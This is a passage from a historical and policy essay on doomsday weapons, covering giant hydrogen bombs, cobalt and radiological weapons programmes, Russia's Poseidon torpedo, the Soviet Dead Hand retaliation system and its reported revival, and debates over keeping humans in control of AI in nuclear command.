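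The argument is weaker for fire, because heat loses less efficiency than blast as bombs get larger. Adamsky and Smirnov thought a full 100-megaton explosion would start a firestorm over an area larger than Maryland. That is roughly nine times the area of medium blast damage. The argument also doesn't settle the case of a bunker deep inside a mountain, where covering more ground doesn't help to break a single, very hard target. Strategic Air Command had wanted its 60-megaton bomb partly for such targets.

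### The American requirement of 1963

On the day of the Soviet test, the White House said that such weapons "would not provide an essential military capability". Twelve days earlier, the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, had privately told Kennedy that the United States could have a bomb in that range within six months to a year if it gave the work the highest priority and accepted delays to other weapons. Scientists at Livermore, meanwhile, wanted to re-examine the military uses of weapons of 50 to 1,000 megatons.

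Finding a use for such large bombs was difficult. In early 1962 a scientist at Sandia, a laboratory that engineers nuclear weapons, told his colleagues that the Soviet test had made people think there must be "a good application for these things" that everyone had overlooked. He wrote that the military would feel good with a few in the stockpile, "even though no known targets justify such weapons". In December Seaborg warned Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, that high-yield weapons would take more effort to build than any weapon the AEC had produced.

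The military still asked for a giant bomb. According to a later memorandum (Joint Chiefs of Staff 1964), the Joint Chiefs recommended in February 1963 that development begin immediately. In March McNamara issued a formal requirement for the largest yield that a B-52 bomber could carry without new nuclear tests. Seaborg answered that this would be 50 megatons, or perhaps 65, and that the first bomb would be ready in 1966 at the earliest. In May Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, reported that the Defense Department wanted to go ahead but the AEC had "so far been cool" (*Memorandum from Kaysen to President Kennedy, May 20*).

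The talks on a test ban then complicated plans for giant bombs. The treaty that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed on 5 August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in outer space, according to the National Security Archive (2003). No one could realistically test a 50-megaton bomb underground. General Curtis LeMay told Kennedy he wanted 100 megatons, but would accept the AEC's assurance that it could develop a 50-megaton bomb without testing. McNamara, who had issued the requirement months before, told Congress that the United States had "no great interest" in such weapons.

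He said this although the Soviet Union was ahead in very large bombs. The CIA's *DCI Briefing to Joint Chiefs of Staff* (1963) judged that Soviet designers could get more yield for a given weight than American ones in such bombs, while the two sides were about equal between 2 and 10 megatons. If American leaders had simply wanted to match every Soviet weapon, they would have had strong reason to match these.

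The treaty banned only the most useful tests of the bomb, so the Pentagon and the AEC could still have built an untested version, but by 1964 they had decided against it. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs*, McGeorge Bundy told President Johnson that both now recommended against developing a high-yield bomb for the B-52. His next sentence begins by noting that the B-52 could already carry two of something, but censors removed the rest. A congressman had revealed in 1961 that a B-52 could carry two 25-megaton bombs, whose combined yield equalled that of the Tsar Bomba as tested.

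A dispute around the same time over a dummy bomb shows how weak the military case had become. The Joint Chiefs wanted to practise dropping an enormous casing from a B-52, and argued that the stockpile needed such a weapon. Jack Howard of the Defense Department found their reasons unpersuasive, according to Seaborg's journal, which Wellerstein quotes. Howard rewrote the request so that its main purpose was to learn what such a bomb would do if someone used it against the United States.

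In April 1964 the Defense Department secretly told Johnson that giant bombs were "significantly superior" against very hard targets such as deep bunkers. For about a decade the United States also kept test equipment ready, aiming to be able to explode a bomb of 50 to 100 megatons within 90 days if the Soviet Union broke the treaty, which it never did. By the late 1960s Sandia was suggesting that the Air Force fill the huge bomb casings with conventional explosives and drop them on Vietnam. In 1976 the laboratory gave NASA the vehicle that moved the casings.

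### Awkward to use, or too destructive?

Wellerstein thinks both countries gave up giant bombs because the bombs were harder to use than smaller ones, and because they made the arms race look ridiculous in a way that thousands of smaller bombs did not. He concludes that aversion to such large explosive yields was not the reason in either country.

For bombs of 50 to 100 megatons, the American evidence supports him on the first point. The US government kept hundreds of 25-megaton bombs and would load two onto one aircraft, so it had no objection to dropping 50 megatons on an enemy. It objected to developing a single 50-megaton bomb because few targets needed one and the laboratories, whose capacity was limited, would have to give up other work.

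The point about ridicule is harder to prove, though officials did worry about appearances. The 1957 study cited bad publicity as a concern. In May 1963 William Foster, who ran the American disarmament agency, warned Seaborg that news of the high-yield studies could damage the country's position in negotiations. At some point the government also barred the AEC from developing bombs too large to fit inside existing aircraft. Wellerstein thinks this was probably because anyone who saw such a bomb would start asking questions. These worries amount to a weak norm that made officials reluctant to be seen building a giant bomb but didn't stop them from studying one in secret.

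Wellerstein's conclusion fits less well at 1,000 megatons and above. The Air Force staff objected mainly to the size of the effects, which might cross borders and kill the wrong people. Soviet officials had a milder form of this concern when they postponed RDS-202 because they could not predict its blast and fallout. Neither objection came from reluctance to kill enemies, so both could still count as making a bomb "harder to use", but they differ from the problem of wastefulness. Better aircraft or a lighter design might make a 100-megaton bomb a less wasteful way to destroy a city, but no improvement in delivery would make a bomb useful if it poisoned its owner's allies. Lack of military usefulness therefore becomes a stronger reason for restraint as a weapon gets closer to a doomsday device, although the direct evidence at that scale is one Air Force study and a council that postponed its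 decision.

The Soviet Union built the Tsar Bomba because Khrushchev wanted the world to fear it, not because it was a useful weapon. It could cause fear even without a target or a practical way to reach one. The scientists who thought the tests unnecessary could not stop him, and they had the bomb ready less than four months after he asked for it.

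## Cobalt bombs and other contamination weapons

Governments could also threaten more people by making a bomb's fallout deadlier without making the explosion bigger. The physicist Leo Szilard publicly described this idea in 1950 as a warning about the arms race. As far as is publicly known, no state built the weapon he described, although several worked on more limited radioactive weapons and then gave them up.

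### Szilard's warning

On 26 February 1950 Szilard and three other scientists discussed the hydrogen bomb on a Chicago radio programme, and the discussion was published as *The Facts about the Hydrogen Bomb* (Bethe, Brown and colleagues, 1950). President Truman had recently ordered work on the bomb, and Szilard complained that Truman had not explained what it meant. Two weeks earlier Albert Einstein had warned that success would make the "annihilation of any life on earth" by radioactive poisoning technically possible.

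Szilard told listeners that a country could alter its hydrogen bombs so that their fallout would kill everybody. He then raised the obvious objection: "Who would want to kill everybody on earth?" He didn't use the name "cobalt bomb", which people gave to the idea in the debate that followed.

His answer was a country losing a war. He imagined the United States about to defeat the Soviet Union after ten years of fighting. The Russians could announce that they would set off their bombs and kill everyone if the Americans invaded Europe or attacked them with atomic weapons. Szilard did not think the Americans could go on under that threat, so the Soviet Union would be "invincible". The United States could protect itself in the same way.

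Harrison Brown, who chaired the discussion, asked whether any nation would kill everyone on earth to avoid defeat. Szilard said he did not know, but thought either country might threaten to, and asked who would risk ignoring the threat. Schelling later expressed the same point in algebra. The threat is also easier to believe when it comes from a government that expects to be destroyed anyway.

Szilard did not foresee that ordinary nuclear weapons would give the superpowers most of this protection, so a bomb that killed everyone would add little.

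Szilard was more interested in where the arms race was leading than in the weapon itself. He expected the United States to spend at least $15 billion a year on moving people out of its vulnerable coastal cities, and he thought a general dispersal would mean moving 30 to 60 million people. Dispersal would not help against radioactivity. Nobody knew enough about the weather to be sure of confining the fallout to an enemy's territory, which is a serious defect in a weapon for an armed force. Brown drew the "ironical conclusion" that it was easier to kill everyone in the world than just a part of them, and Szilard agreed.

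### How other scientists judged it

James Arnold, a scientist at the University of Chicago, examined Szilard's claim in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* later that year. He concluded that a bomb that could kill nearly everyone might be possible, but that it would cost $4 billion to $40 billion and take perhaps five or ten years of work. According to a newspaper account, *Hydrogen Bomb Could End All Life on Earth, Report*, he saw no "immediate danger" that anyone would take on such a burden. He doubted that the bomb would kill everyone, but he called it "an ominous circumstance" that existing technology came so close.

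Arnold's range includes the $10 billion that Kahn assumed ten years later. Even the top of that range was less than the United States spent on defence in a single year at the height of the Korean War. Arnold's estimate is therefore a better explanation of why nobody was likely to build the bomb in 1950 than of why nobody built one later.

The student newspaper *The Harvard Crimson* (1950) objected that the *New York Times* had covered the disagreement between Szilard and Arnold as a matter of costs and mechanics, in its science column. "It is a hell of a place for it," the students wrote. They thought the important question was whether people would be smart enough to prevent the use of such a bomb.

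In 1961, after Kahn's book had made doomsday machines famous, the physicist W. H. Clark returned to the subject in the *Bulletin*. According to Time magazine, Clark concluded that humanity would survive, "though it will be a close thing". He thought extermination would take a major effort by one or both of the great powers, and that lesser states could at most manage "destroying most people and making the rest miserable".

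Both men therefore doubted that a cobalt bomb would cause extinction. But a weapon that kills most of humanity is still a doomsday device, so their doubts are no reason to think that states lacked the option. Clark's remark about lesser states also counts against the argument that countries desperate enough to want such a weapon could not afford it.

### Thin evidence of military interest

Scientists' warnings about the cobalt bomb are much better documented than any military plan to build one. Writers often claim that the US Air Force asked for salted bombs and seriously investigated them, but they usually cite no source.

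In the best-known story, General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces in Korea, suggested dropping small cobalt bombs on the Korean border, and his superiors refused. The physicist Max Tegmark tells this story in *Dr. Strangelove is back* (2015). It probably comes from an interview that MacArthur gave the journalist Bob Considine in 1954. Considine described the interview in a 1964 book, which Blaine Taylor quotes in an article on MacArthur's plan.

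MacArthur said he could have won the Korean War in ten days by dropping dozens of atomic bombs. According to Foreign Policy In Focus' *The Award for Most Inventive Use of a Nuclear Weapon Goes to*, he would then have spread "a belt of radioactive cobalt" from one coast to the other. Spreading radioactive material to close off ground would have made the belt a radiological weapon, not a cobalt bomb. MacArthur was describing years later what he would have done, so his account is weak evidence that he asked for this during the war.

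Britain put cobalt into a nuclear test at Maralinga, South Australia, in September 1957. It was a tracer meant to help scientists measure the explosion. Cobalt pellets on the ground later fed rumours that Britain was working on a cobalt bomb.

### Five programmes for radiological weapons

Radiological weapons have a much fuller record. In May 1941 the novelist Robert Heinlein published a story about radioactive dust as a weapon, and in the same month an official American report listed scattering radioactive material over enemy territory as one of three military uses of atomic fission. American and British officers feared that Germany was developing such weapons and took precautions against them when planning the Normandy landings.

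In *Death Dust*, Potter and colleagues examined where the push for the weapon came from in each of five countries. Their starting point was the political scientist Matthew Evangelista's earlier finding that, during the Cold War, new American weapons tended to start with scientists and the officers they dealt with, while Soviet ones tended to start with orders from above in response to foreign technology.

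| Country | Main advocates | How far it got | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Scientists and technical officials | Tests | Production trouble, rival weapons, no compelling mission |
| Soviet Union | Senior officials, worried by American interest | Tests of prototypes | Rival weapons, loss of sponsors, bureaucratic barriers |
| Britain | A few scientists and defence officials | Research | Better alternatives, above all Britain's own nuclear bomb |
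| Egypt | Apparently one arms merchant | Attempts to buy material abroad | Unclear, but unrelated to progress on a nuclear bomb |
| Iraq | Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, among others | Tests of three prototypes | Technical and political obstacles |

They also drew on five families of explanation for why states adopt new weapons or drop them:

- **Security:** states respond to threats and copy their rivals' weapons.
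- **Bureaucratic politics:** officials and organisations bargain for what suits them.
- **Science and technology:** scientists think of new weapons and campaign for them.
- **Resources:** a state needs money, and armed forces that can change how they work.
- **Status:** a weapon can make a country look modern or powerful.

Security concerns help explain why the Soviet programme began, because Soviet officials were reacting to American interest in the weapon. They hardly explain the American programme, which scientists promoted without much reference to any Soviet threat. Bureaucratic politics and resources better explain why the American programme ended. Its advocates persuaded technical officials to pay for tests but never won over the armed services, Congress or the White House. Status probably mattered little, since a secret programme can't impress anyone.

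### Why the programmes ended

Radiological weapons were harder to make than they looked. Potter and colleagues explained in an interview about their research that both superpowers had trouble producing and maintaining them. The United States never built dedicated facilities for them and gave priority to producing plutonium for nuclear bombs. A radiological arsenal would therefore have used industrial capacity that could have made nuclear bombs instead. The Atomic Energy Commission gave a similar reason for its lack of enthusiasm for a 50-megaton bomb.

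Nuclear and chemical weapons also did the same jobs better. British advocates of radiological weapons eventually admitted this, although some discussion continued at the country's atomic research establishment after Britain's first nuclear test in 1952. But competition from nuclear weapons can't be the whole explanation, because Iraq never had a nuclear bomb and still abandoned the radiological programme it had pursued during its war with Iran.

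Low estimates of the enemy's effort mattered most in the United States, where the programme's advocates could not point to a Soviet lead. The American programme might have lasted longer if Washington had known about the Soviet tests. Secrecy therefore accidentally restrained the United States, but not the Soviet Union, which had heard of the American work.

The Soviet programme had the kind of senior supporters that the American one always lacked, but they had gone by 1958, and the programme faded. The giant bomb RDS-202 had lost its sponsor in much the same way. Losing a sponsor most harms a weapon that few other people want, however. Soviet nuclear missiles did not depend on any one minister's career, because the armed forces had an obvious use for them. The loss of sponsors therefore looks too much like a symptom of limited military usefulness to count as a fully separate cause.

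None of these reasons is moral. Health and safety concerns contributed to the end of the Soviet programme, but Potter and colleagues give these concerns less weight than the other causes. Some officials found radiological weapons horrific but thought them inevitable, while others wanted them until more powerful nuclear arms could replace them. In some cases planners saw civilians as the main target. Officials may have had scruples they did not write down, but the weapons they chose instead could kill far more people.

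Governments understood that the public would find radiological weapons shameful, and they used this against their enemies. In 1953 a Soviet film, *Silver Dust*, showed Americans testing radioactive dust on civilians. Members of the Soviet Union's own radiological testing programme advised the film-makers. Around the time it invaded Ukraine in 2022, Russia accused the Ukrainians, without evidence, of developing radiological weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union also drafted a treaty against these weapons, but it never came into force.

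The contamination weapons programmes are only indirect evidence about doomsday devices. The weapons were meant for limited purposes, such as closing off ground or poisoning a particular area, and nobody cancelled a programme because it might end humanity. The programmes do suggest that armed forces will abandon a frightening weapon if another one works better, which would count against a doomsday device too.

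### Poseidon, a possible exception

In November 2015 Russian television showed President Vladimir Putin meeting defence officials, one of whom held a page about a giant nuclear-powered torpedo. According to the page, the torpedo was meant to damage an enemy's coastal economy and create wide zones of radioactive contamination, unusable for a long time. The Kremlin said the cameras had caught secret material by mistake. Tegmark, quoting Strangelove on secrecy, thought the leak was deliberate and that the torpedo seemed to contain a cobalt bomb.

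Russia now calls the torpedo Poseidon. *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo* (Liang and Karamitsu, 2025) reports that when Putin announced it in March 2018, he justified it as an answer to American missile defences and to the American withdrawal from the treaty that had limited them. This is an argument about assured retaliation. Missile defences can't stop an underwater weapon, so Russia could still strike back if those defences one day stopped its missiles.

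On 29 October 2025 Putin said that a submarine had launched a Poseidon, whose reactor had then started and powered it for some time. According to SpaceWar, he said there was "no way to intercept" it. bne IntelliNews' *Russia tests nuclear-powered Poseidon torpedo, Putin says* also quotes him as claiming that it was significantly more powerful than the Sarmat, Russia's newest intercontinental missile.

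Accounts of the warhead differ widely. A Russian defence industry source told the state news agency TASS that it could have a yield of up to two megatons, less than twice that of the largest American bomb in 2021. Euromaidan Press' *Russia tests 100-megaton Poseidon torpedo capable of radioactive tsunami* gives a yield of 100 megatons and says the warhead is "assumed to be a cobalt bomb". *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports only a rumoured large yield, "possibly in the multi-megaton range".

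Kristensen and colleagues also warn that reports on nuclear forces often repeat one another's estimates, sometimes without readers noticing, until the numbers are inflated. The 100-megaton figure may have spread this way. The 2015 page is better evidence that somebody in Russia wanted a contamination weapon, but it describes an intention from more than ten years ago, not the warhead that engineers later built.

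The project has also moved slowly. The submarine *Khabarovsk*, the first of a class designed to carry the torpedo, was due to join the navy in 2020. It first put to sea on 17 August 2026, according to Nilsen's *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (2026). Kristensen and colleagues did not believe that Poseidon was operational as of March 2026, and they say its delivery to the navy is planned for 2027. Specialists consulted by the newspaper *Izvestia* expect the first torpedoes to go on combat duty by the end of the 2020s, according to Lenta.ru's *Российский ядерный «Посейдон» подежурит где-то в океане* (2026).

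Even on the darker reading, Poseidon is not a doomsday device. Nilsen explains that people call it a doomsday weapon because Russia would use it to finish off the enemy after the first exchange of warheads in a nuclear war. Its targets are coasts, and the *Khabarovsk* can reportedly carry six of the torpedoes. If Clark was right that extermination would take a major effort by a great power, a few submarines would fall well short of that effort.

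Poseidon could still be the first contamination weapon that any state has deployed. That would weaken the argument from military usefulness, since the Soviet Union had already tried such weapons and lost interest. One possible reason for the change is that long-lasting contamination hinders an army that wants to cross or occupy the ground, but is much less of a problem for a state that only wants to threaten revenge. Potter and colleagues leave open whether Poseidon is an outlier or the start of a revival.

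Russia may not need the special warhead. An expert quoted by Nilsen's newspaper, the *Barents Observer*, called Poseidon primarily a psychological weapon, and rumours of a cobalt bomb frighten people whether or not one exists. With an ordinary nuclear warhead, Russia could keep that fear alive without building or testing anything new.

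## Automatic retaliation, from the Soviet Dead Hand to AI

In the 1970s Soviet planners feared that an American decapitation strike would leave no one to launch their thousands of warheads. The Soviet Union responded with Perimeter, better known as the Dead Hand, a backup system for passing on the order to retaliate. No state is known to have come closer to Kahn's automatic trigger, though Perimeter would launch an ordinary nuclear arsenal rather than set off a device built to kill everyone.

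### Half an hour's warning

*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull 1995) collects interviews with Soviet officers and weapons designers, conducted for the Pentagon. One of the officers, General Varfolomei Korobushin, had been responsible for control systems in the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the land-based missiles. He said that Soviet satellites could detect an American launch about 30 minutes before impact, but officers did not count an attack as confirmed until radar picked up the missiles, about 14 minutes before the first one landed. An order from Moscow took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites. That left the leadership a little over ten minutes to decide.

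The leaders could strike first if an attack looked imminent, launch during those few minutes on satellite and radar evidence, or wait for the explosions before retaliating. Waiting was the only choice that ruled out a war over a false alarm, but it was also the most likely to leave nobody in charge. Viktor Surikov, a former deputy director of a missile research institute, told Hines and colleagues that the officials who really understood Soviet missiles and communications did not believe they could survive an attack and respond effectively. He thought this was the main reason Soviet planners leaned towards striking first.

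Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, describe a 1972 exercise in which Soviet leaders heard that an American attack would kill 80 million of their citizens. A general who was there said that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, "trembled" when officers asked him to push a button, and that he checked with his defence minister that it was definitely an exercise.

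Perimeter was meant to make waiting safer. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, and the journalist Nicholas Thompson have both described how it works. Their accounts differ in details, but the outline has five steps:

1. **Activation.** The leadership issues a "preliminary command", which raises the readiness of the forces and allows a launch order to go through.
2. **Signs of attack.** Sensors look for the light, radiation, shock and pressure of nuclear explosions on the country's own territory.
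3. **Loss of contact.** The command post checks whether it can still reach the leadership. If it can, it waits for orders.
4. **The duty crew.** If contact is gone, authority to order the launch passes to the officers on duty in a protected bunker.
5. **Command rockets.** Rockets carrying radio equipment instead of warheads fly over the country and broadcast the order to the missiles that are left.

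The last step needs few people. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, explains that surviving missiles in silos would launch on receiving the signal, without their crews carrying out launch procedures. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles fired 40 minutes apart and took them for an ordinary test. Blair (1993), in *Russia’s Doomsday Weapons*, revealed that the Soviets had been exercising the system, which went into service two months after the launches.

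Podvig points out that, strictly speaking, Perimeter is only the command rockets, and that Russia has other ways of delivering an order. The Dead Hand is the wider arrangement that lets a reserve command post act when the leadership is silent. People disagree over whether the system is automatic partly because they use one name for both.

Accounts also differ on when the system would be activated. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson 2009) describes a system that lies semi-dormant until a high official switches it on in a crisis. Podvig thinks the leadership would normally issue the preliminary command only after early warning had detected missiles in flight. The difference matters because the system has more chances to go wrong the longer it is active, and a crisis can last for weeks, while a missile flight lasts half an hour.

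On either account, retaliation requires explosions. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019), Podvig's website, argues that Russia would not retaliate before confirming nuclear detonations on its territory. Waiting for this confirmation protects against the most familiar kind of false alarm, in which a satellite or radar shows missiles that do not exist.

Requiring a loss of contact as well as signs of an explosion protects less well against a real explosion that is not an attack. If false signs of an explosion and a false loss of contact each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring, and the two were independent, the chance of both would be one in a million. But a single nuclear explosion in Moscow, from an accident or a terrorist bomb, could produce signs of an explosion and cut off contact at the same time. The remaining safeguards would then be the activation step and the officers in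 the bunker.

### Four witnesses, four accounts

People who worked on the system disagree about whether those officers have to do anything.

| Witness | Position | What he said about the trigger | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin | Former deputy chief of staff, Strategic Rocket Forces | Sensors would launch the command rockets and no one need push a button, but the system was off outside crises | Interviewer's notes, December 1992 |
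| Andrian Danilevich | General Staff specialist on strategy | The military explored automatic triggers, judged them too dangerous and dropped them | Audio tape, December 1992 |
| Viktor Surikov | Former deputy director of a missile institute | His team designed a sensor trigger, but the chief of the General Staff rejected it | Interviewer's notes, September 1993 |
| Valery Yarynich | Colonel who worked on nuclear command and control | Officers in a protected command post take the final decision | Conversations with researchers and journalists |

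Surikov's account undermines Korobushin's. He said that his institute's director and the Communist Party's secretary for military industry had approved the sensor trigger, but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev turned it down on the advice of Korobushin, a general he trusted. If Surikov was right, Korobushin had told the Americans that Russia possessed a device he had helped to stop. Surikov had little reason to invent the rejection of his own design, although he may not have known about anything that other institutes built later.

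Danilevich was less consistent than the table suggests. He first said that after a massive strike, confirmed by seismic activity, a missile would take off and signal the remaining weapons to launch. When his interviewer, John Hines, remarked that someone had to push a button first in the American version, Danilevich seemed to agree that the Soviet one worked the same way. He later said that a fully automatic system had been rejected because it could start a nuclear war by accident. These answers are easiest to reconcile if the signal travelled automatically once somebody had launched the missile.

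The interviewing methods could also have introduced errors. Hines and colleagues taped conversations when they could, but otherwise relied on notes or summaries written from memory. Many Soviet officials disliked tape recorders, and in 1989 and 1990 several were far from convinced that the Cold War was over. The interviewers sometimes prompted people with provocative statements or information from other sources. They tried to see each person alone, but Vitalii Kataev, an official from the Communist Party's defence department, sat in on Korobushin's interview and joined in.

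Burr and Savranskaya note that Korobushin was one of several interviewees who described an automatic trigger that was deployed but stayed off outside crises. But witnesses who know one another, or who hear one another's stories from the interviewer, are not fully independent. Hines interviewed Danilevich four days after interviewing Korobushin, and introduced the subject by telling Danilevich what "other people" had said about a Dead Hand.

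A document from 1985 is more useful than any of these memories. In it, Oleg Belyakov, who headed the party's defence industry department, complained that a proposal for fully automatic retaliation had not received enough attention. According to *Could a machine give Russia’s nuclear launch order?* (Khodorkovsky, 2026), the plan was for the leadership to switch the system to automatic when nuclear war seemed imminent and officially tell the enemy that it had done so. Belyakov would have had no reason to complain if the military had already been running the system that way.

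Soviet planners had also considered a version in which the command rockets would launch unless someone sent an order to stop them within a set time. According to The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026), Podvig's book on Russian nuclear forces reports that they abandoned this version because they might be unable to stop it. This concern, which was also Kahn's objection about control, shaped the design of an actual weapon.

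The evidence suggests that in the mid-1980s the Soviet Union left the final decision to people. It is less clear whether the equipment also had an automatic setting that nobody used. Korobushin said the system was off outside crises, but that might not have been much of a limit if officials could see several years as one long crisis. Kataev told the same interviewer that his department had regarded the early 1980s as a "pre-wartime period" and kept somebody on duty every night.

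### A deterrent aimed at its owners

Strangelove's complaint about secrecy seems to apply to Perimeter too, because the Soviet government told the United States nothing about it. Thompson writes that the Soviets were secretive by habit and worried that the Americans would find a way to disable the system. His third reason for the silence, in a passage reprinted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), is that the Soviets also built the system "to deter themselves".

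Perimeter reduces the pressure on a Soviet leader to launch early, and it can do so even if the enemy has never heard of it. When radar shows missiles on the way, a leader who believes that waiting will leave his country unable to respond has to decide within minutes, and a mistaken launch would start a nuclear war. A leader who trusts Perimeter can instead issue the preliminary command and wait to see whether anything explodes. If the alarm is false, he can cancel the alert. If it is real, the officers in the bunker can retaliate after his death.

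This is a good argument for a backup system, but there is little evidence that Perimeter calmed anybody, and no one has shown that a Soviet leader ever held back from launching because he trusted it. Korobushin said the main aim of his work on control systems was to let the Soviet Union launch as soon as it detected an attack. The Soviet Union built and maintained that capability alongside Perimeter, so its leaders could still feel pressure to use it. But Podvig describes waiting out an attack as the main Soviet approach from the early 1970s. If he is right, Perimeter made an existing plan more believable to the people who would have to carry it out.

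The argument also works only if a leader expects the backup to wait for real explosions. A machine that could launch on a radar warning would put him back under the same pressure, because he would have to decide within minutes whether to stop it.

Secrecy reduced the system's value as a deterrent. A decapitation strike is tempting only to a government that thinks it will work. The system could have made Americans doubt this, but the Soviet Union did not tell them about it. Belyakov's proposal to notify the enemy suggests that at least some officials understood the problem.

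The United States had most of the same parts. It deployed command missiles in its Emergency Rocket Communications System and built seismic and radiation sensors to detect nuclear explosions around the world. According to Thompson, it never joined them into an automatic system because it feared accidents and "the one mistake that could end it all".

Fear of accidents may not be the whole explanation, since the Soviet Union feared them too. The United States also had less need of a Dead Hand. Burr and Savranskaya note that Soviet geography made it hard to deploy missile submarines, so Moscow relied more heavily on land-based missiles. A submarine at sea is difficult to find and can wait for days, which makes a sudden strike on the capital less attractive. Danilevich similarly thought that automatic triggers no longer made much difference once the Soviet Union had mobile missiles, submarines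 and several separate command centres. He added that a tenth of the original arsenal would have been enough to cause unacceptable damage.

### The bunker under Kosvinsky Kamen

In September 2026 three news organisations reported that Russia had revived the system. According to Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026), the Danish outlet went through more than two million Russian military procurement documents with the *Sunday Times* and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group. Danwatch had collected the documents from a public database, using servers in Russia, Kazakhstan and Belarus to get round access restrictions.

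Thousands of the orders were for Object 1335, a command bunker inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. Between 2018 and 2024 the Russian military bought enough steel for three Eiffel Towers and more than 600 kilometres of electric cable for the site. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia upgrades secret Ural bunker tied to ‘Dead Hand’ nuclear command system* (2026) adds that construction records show at least 24 underground spaces, and that the main entrance and the emergency exits are about 2.5 kilometres apart. One former soldier said people travelled through the tunnels by bus.

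Nobody seriously disputes the building work, but its purpose is unclear. Jeffrey Lewis, a nuclear security expert at Stanford, told Danwatch that the simplest explanation was that the Russians were "probably putting the Dead Hand back into operation". The Kremlin did not answer the reporters' questions.

Viktor Khalin, a retired major general, helped develop Perimeter and returned in the mid-2000s to lead work on a new control component. He wrote in a newspaper for veterans of the missile forces that Russia could now retaliate in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. According to Khodorkovsky, a person still makes the final decision in the automated mode, while in the automatic mode the leadership switches the system on and it can then retaliate without a further human decision once the programmed conditions are met. The Insider quotes Khalin as writing in 2026 that the facility had the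 "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike".

Khalin was well placed to know, but he was describing his own work, for readers likely to admire it, at a time when Russia was advertising its nuclear strength. His words are good evidence that the equipment has an automatic mode, but not that anyone has switched it on or that Russian plans call for doing so.

Podvig replied, "You cannot reactivate the Dead Hand since it has never been deactivated." He relied partly on a poster the Dossier Center had found, which gives a history of the military unit that runs the bunker. The poster dates the first proposals to the late 1970s and the start of construction to 1982, and Podvig thinks it leaves no doubt that the facility had been operating for some time. A Russian colonel, Y. Andreyev, wrote in 2025 that the site had gone on combat duty in 2023 after years of trial operation.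 That could mean that the bunker itself first entered full service in 2023, or only that its latest equipment did.

Podvig accepts that Russia carried out a significant upgrade, which probably expanded what the bunker can do, but he sees no sign that the basic principles of Russian command and control have changed. He also rejects the idea that the project shows paranoia, since any nuclear state wants a command system that can survive an attack. He is persuasive on this point, because a state that fears decapitation and relies on retaliation would want to strengthen its bunkers whether or not it planned to automate anything.

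Podvig's treatment of the automatic mode is less satisfying. He says this capability "existed back in the 1980s as well", which fits Korobushin's testimony but is hard to reconcile with Surikov's statement that the trigger was never realised. In 2006 Podvig wrote that Perimeter "did not and does not have an 'automatic response'". Both statements can be true if he meant only the rockets in 2006 and the whole command system in 2026. Even so, a reader of the earlier post would not have guessed that an automatic mode was possible.

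He also doubts that the automatic mode would make much difference in a bunker. He argues that an officer who sees a red light and turns a key does much the same thing as a wire running from the light to the key. Khodorkovsky disagrees, arguing that the officer can hesitate, question the information and check it again. Studying the equipment cannot settle the matter, because the answer depends on what the officer knows and how he behaves.

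### An American dead hand, and promises not to build one

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, argued on the website War on the Rocks that the United States needed a "dead hand" of its own. They thought hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles would soon leave a president too little time to recognise an attack, choose a response and send the order. They suggested a system based on artificial intelligence that would detect an attack, choose a response from options set in advance and direct the forces.

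The system Lowther and McGiffin proposed would have been more dangerous than Perimeter. Perimeter gives its owners time because it waits for explosions and for silence from the leadership. Lowther and McGiffin wanted a system fast enough to keep up with the attack, so it would have had to act on warning data, the source of false alarms. They shared the Soviet planners' fear but proposed to speed up the decision rather than make it safe to wait.

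Critics replied that American submarines could already retaliate after any surprise attack, so the president did not have to decide within minutes. They also pointed out that engineers would have to train such a system on simulations because they would have no data from real nuclear attacks. That September, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said he strongly favoured AI across the department, but that nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause.

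Governments then began to promise to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must decide whether to use a weapon. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to do so for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024 President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month Biden signed a defence law that made it American policy not to let AI weaken the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

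Efforts to turn these promises into a wider rule have been less successful. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of bringing AI into nuclear command and control, but the United States and Russia voted against it. The United States had already accepted human control as its own policy, so its vote was not simply a rejection of that principle. The vote suggests that the largest nuclear powers prefer to set such limits themselves and interpret them as they like.

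The Biden–Xi statement is the only one of these commitments that two nuclear rivals made together, but it is narrow. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons and does not mention the systems that warn a president of an attack. It is also easy to keep, because neither country was known to be planning to give that decision to a machine, and it gives neither government a way to check what the other has done. The American promise of 2022 goes further, because it also covers "informing" the decision, which includes the warning that comes before it.

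Podvig thinks the automation to worry about is at that earlier stage. In both Russia and the United States, this means assessing early-warning data, and in Russia it also means issuing the preliminary command. Computers already do much of this work. A state could keep its promise about the final decision and still leave its leader ten minutes to act on a machine's mistaken conclusion.

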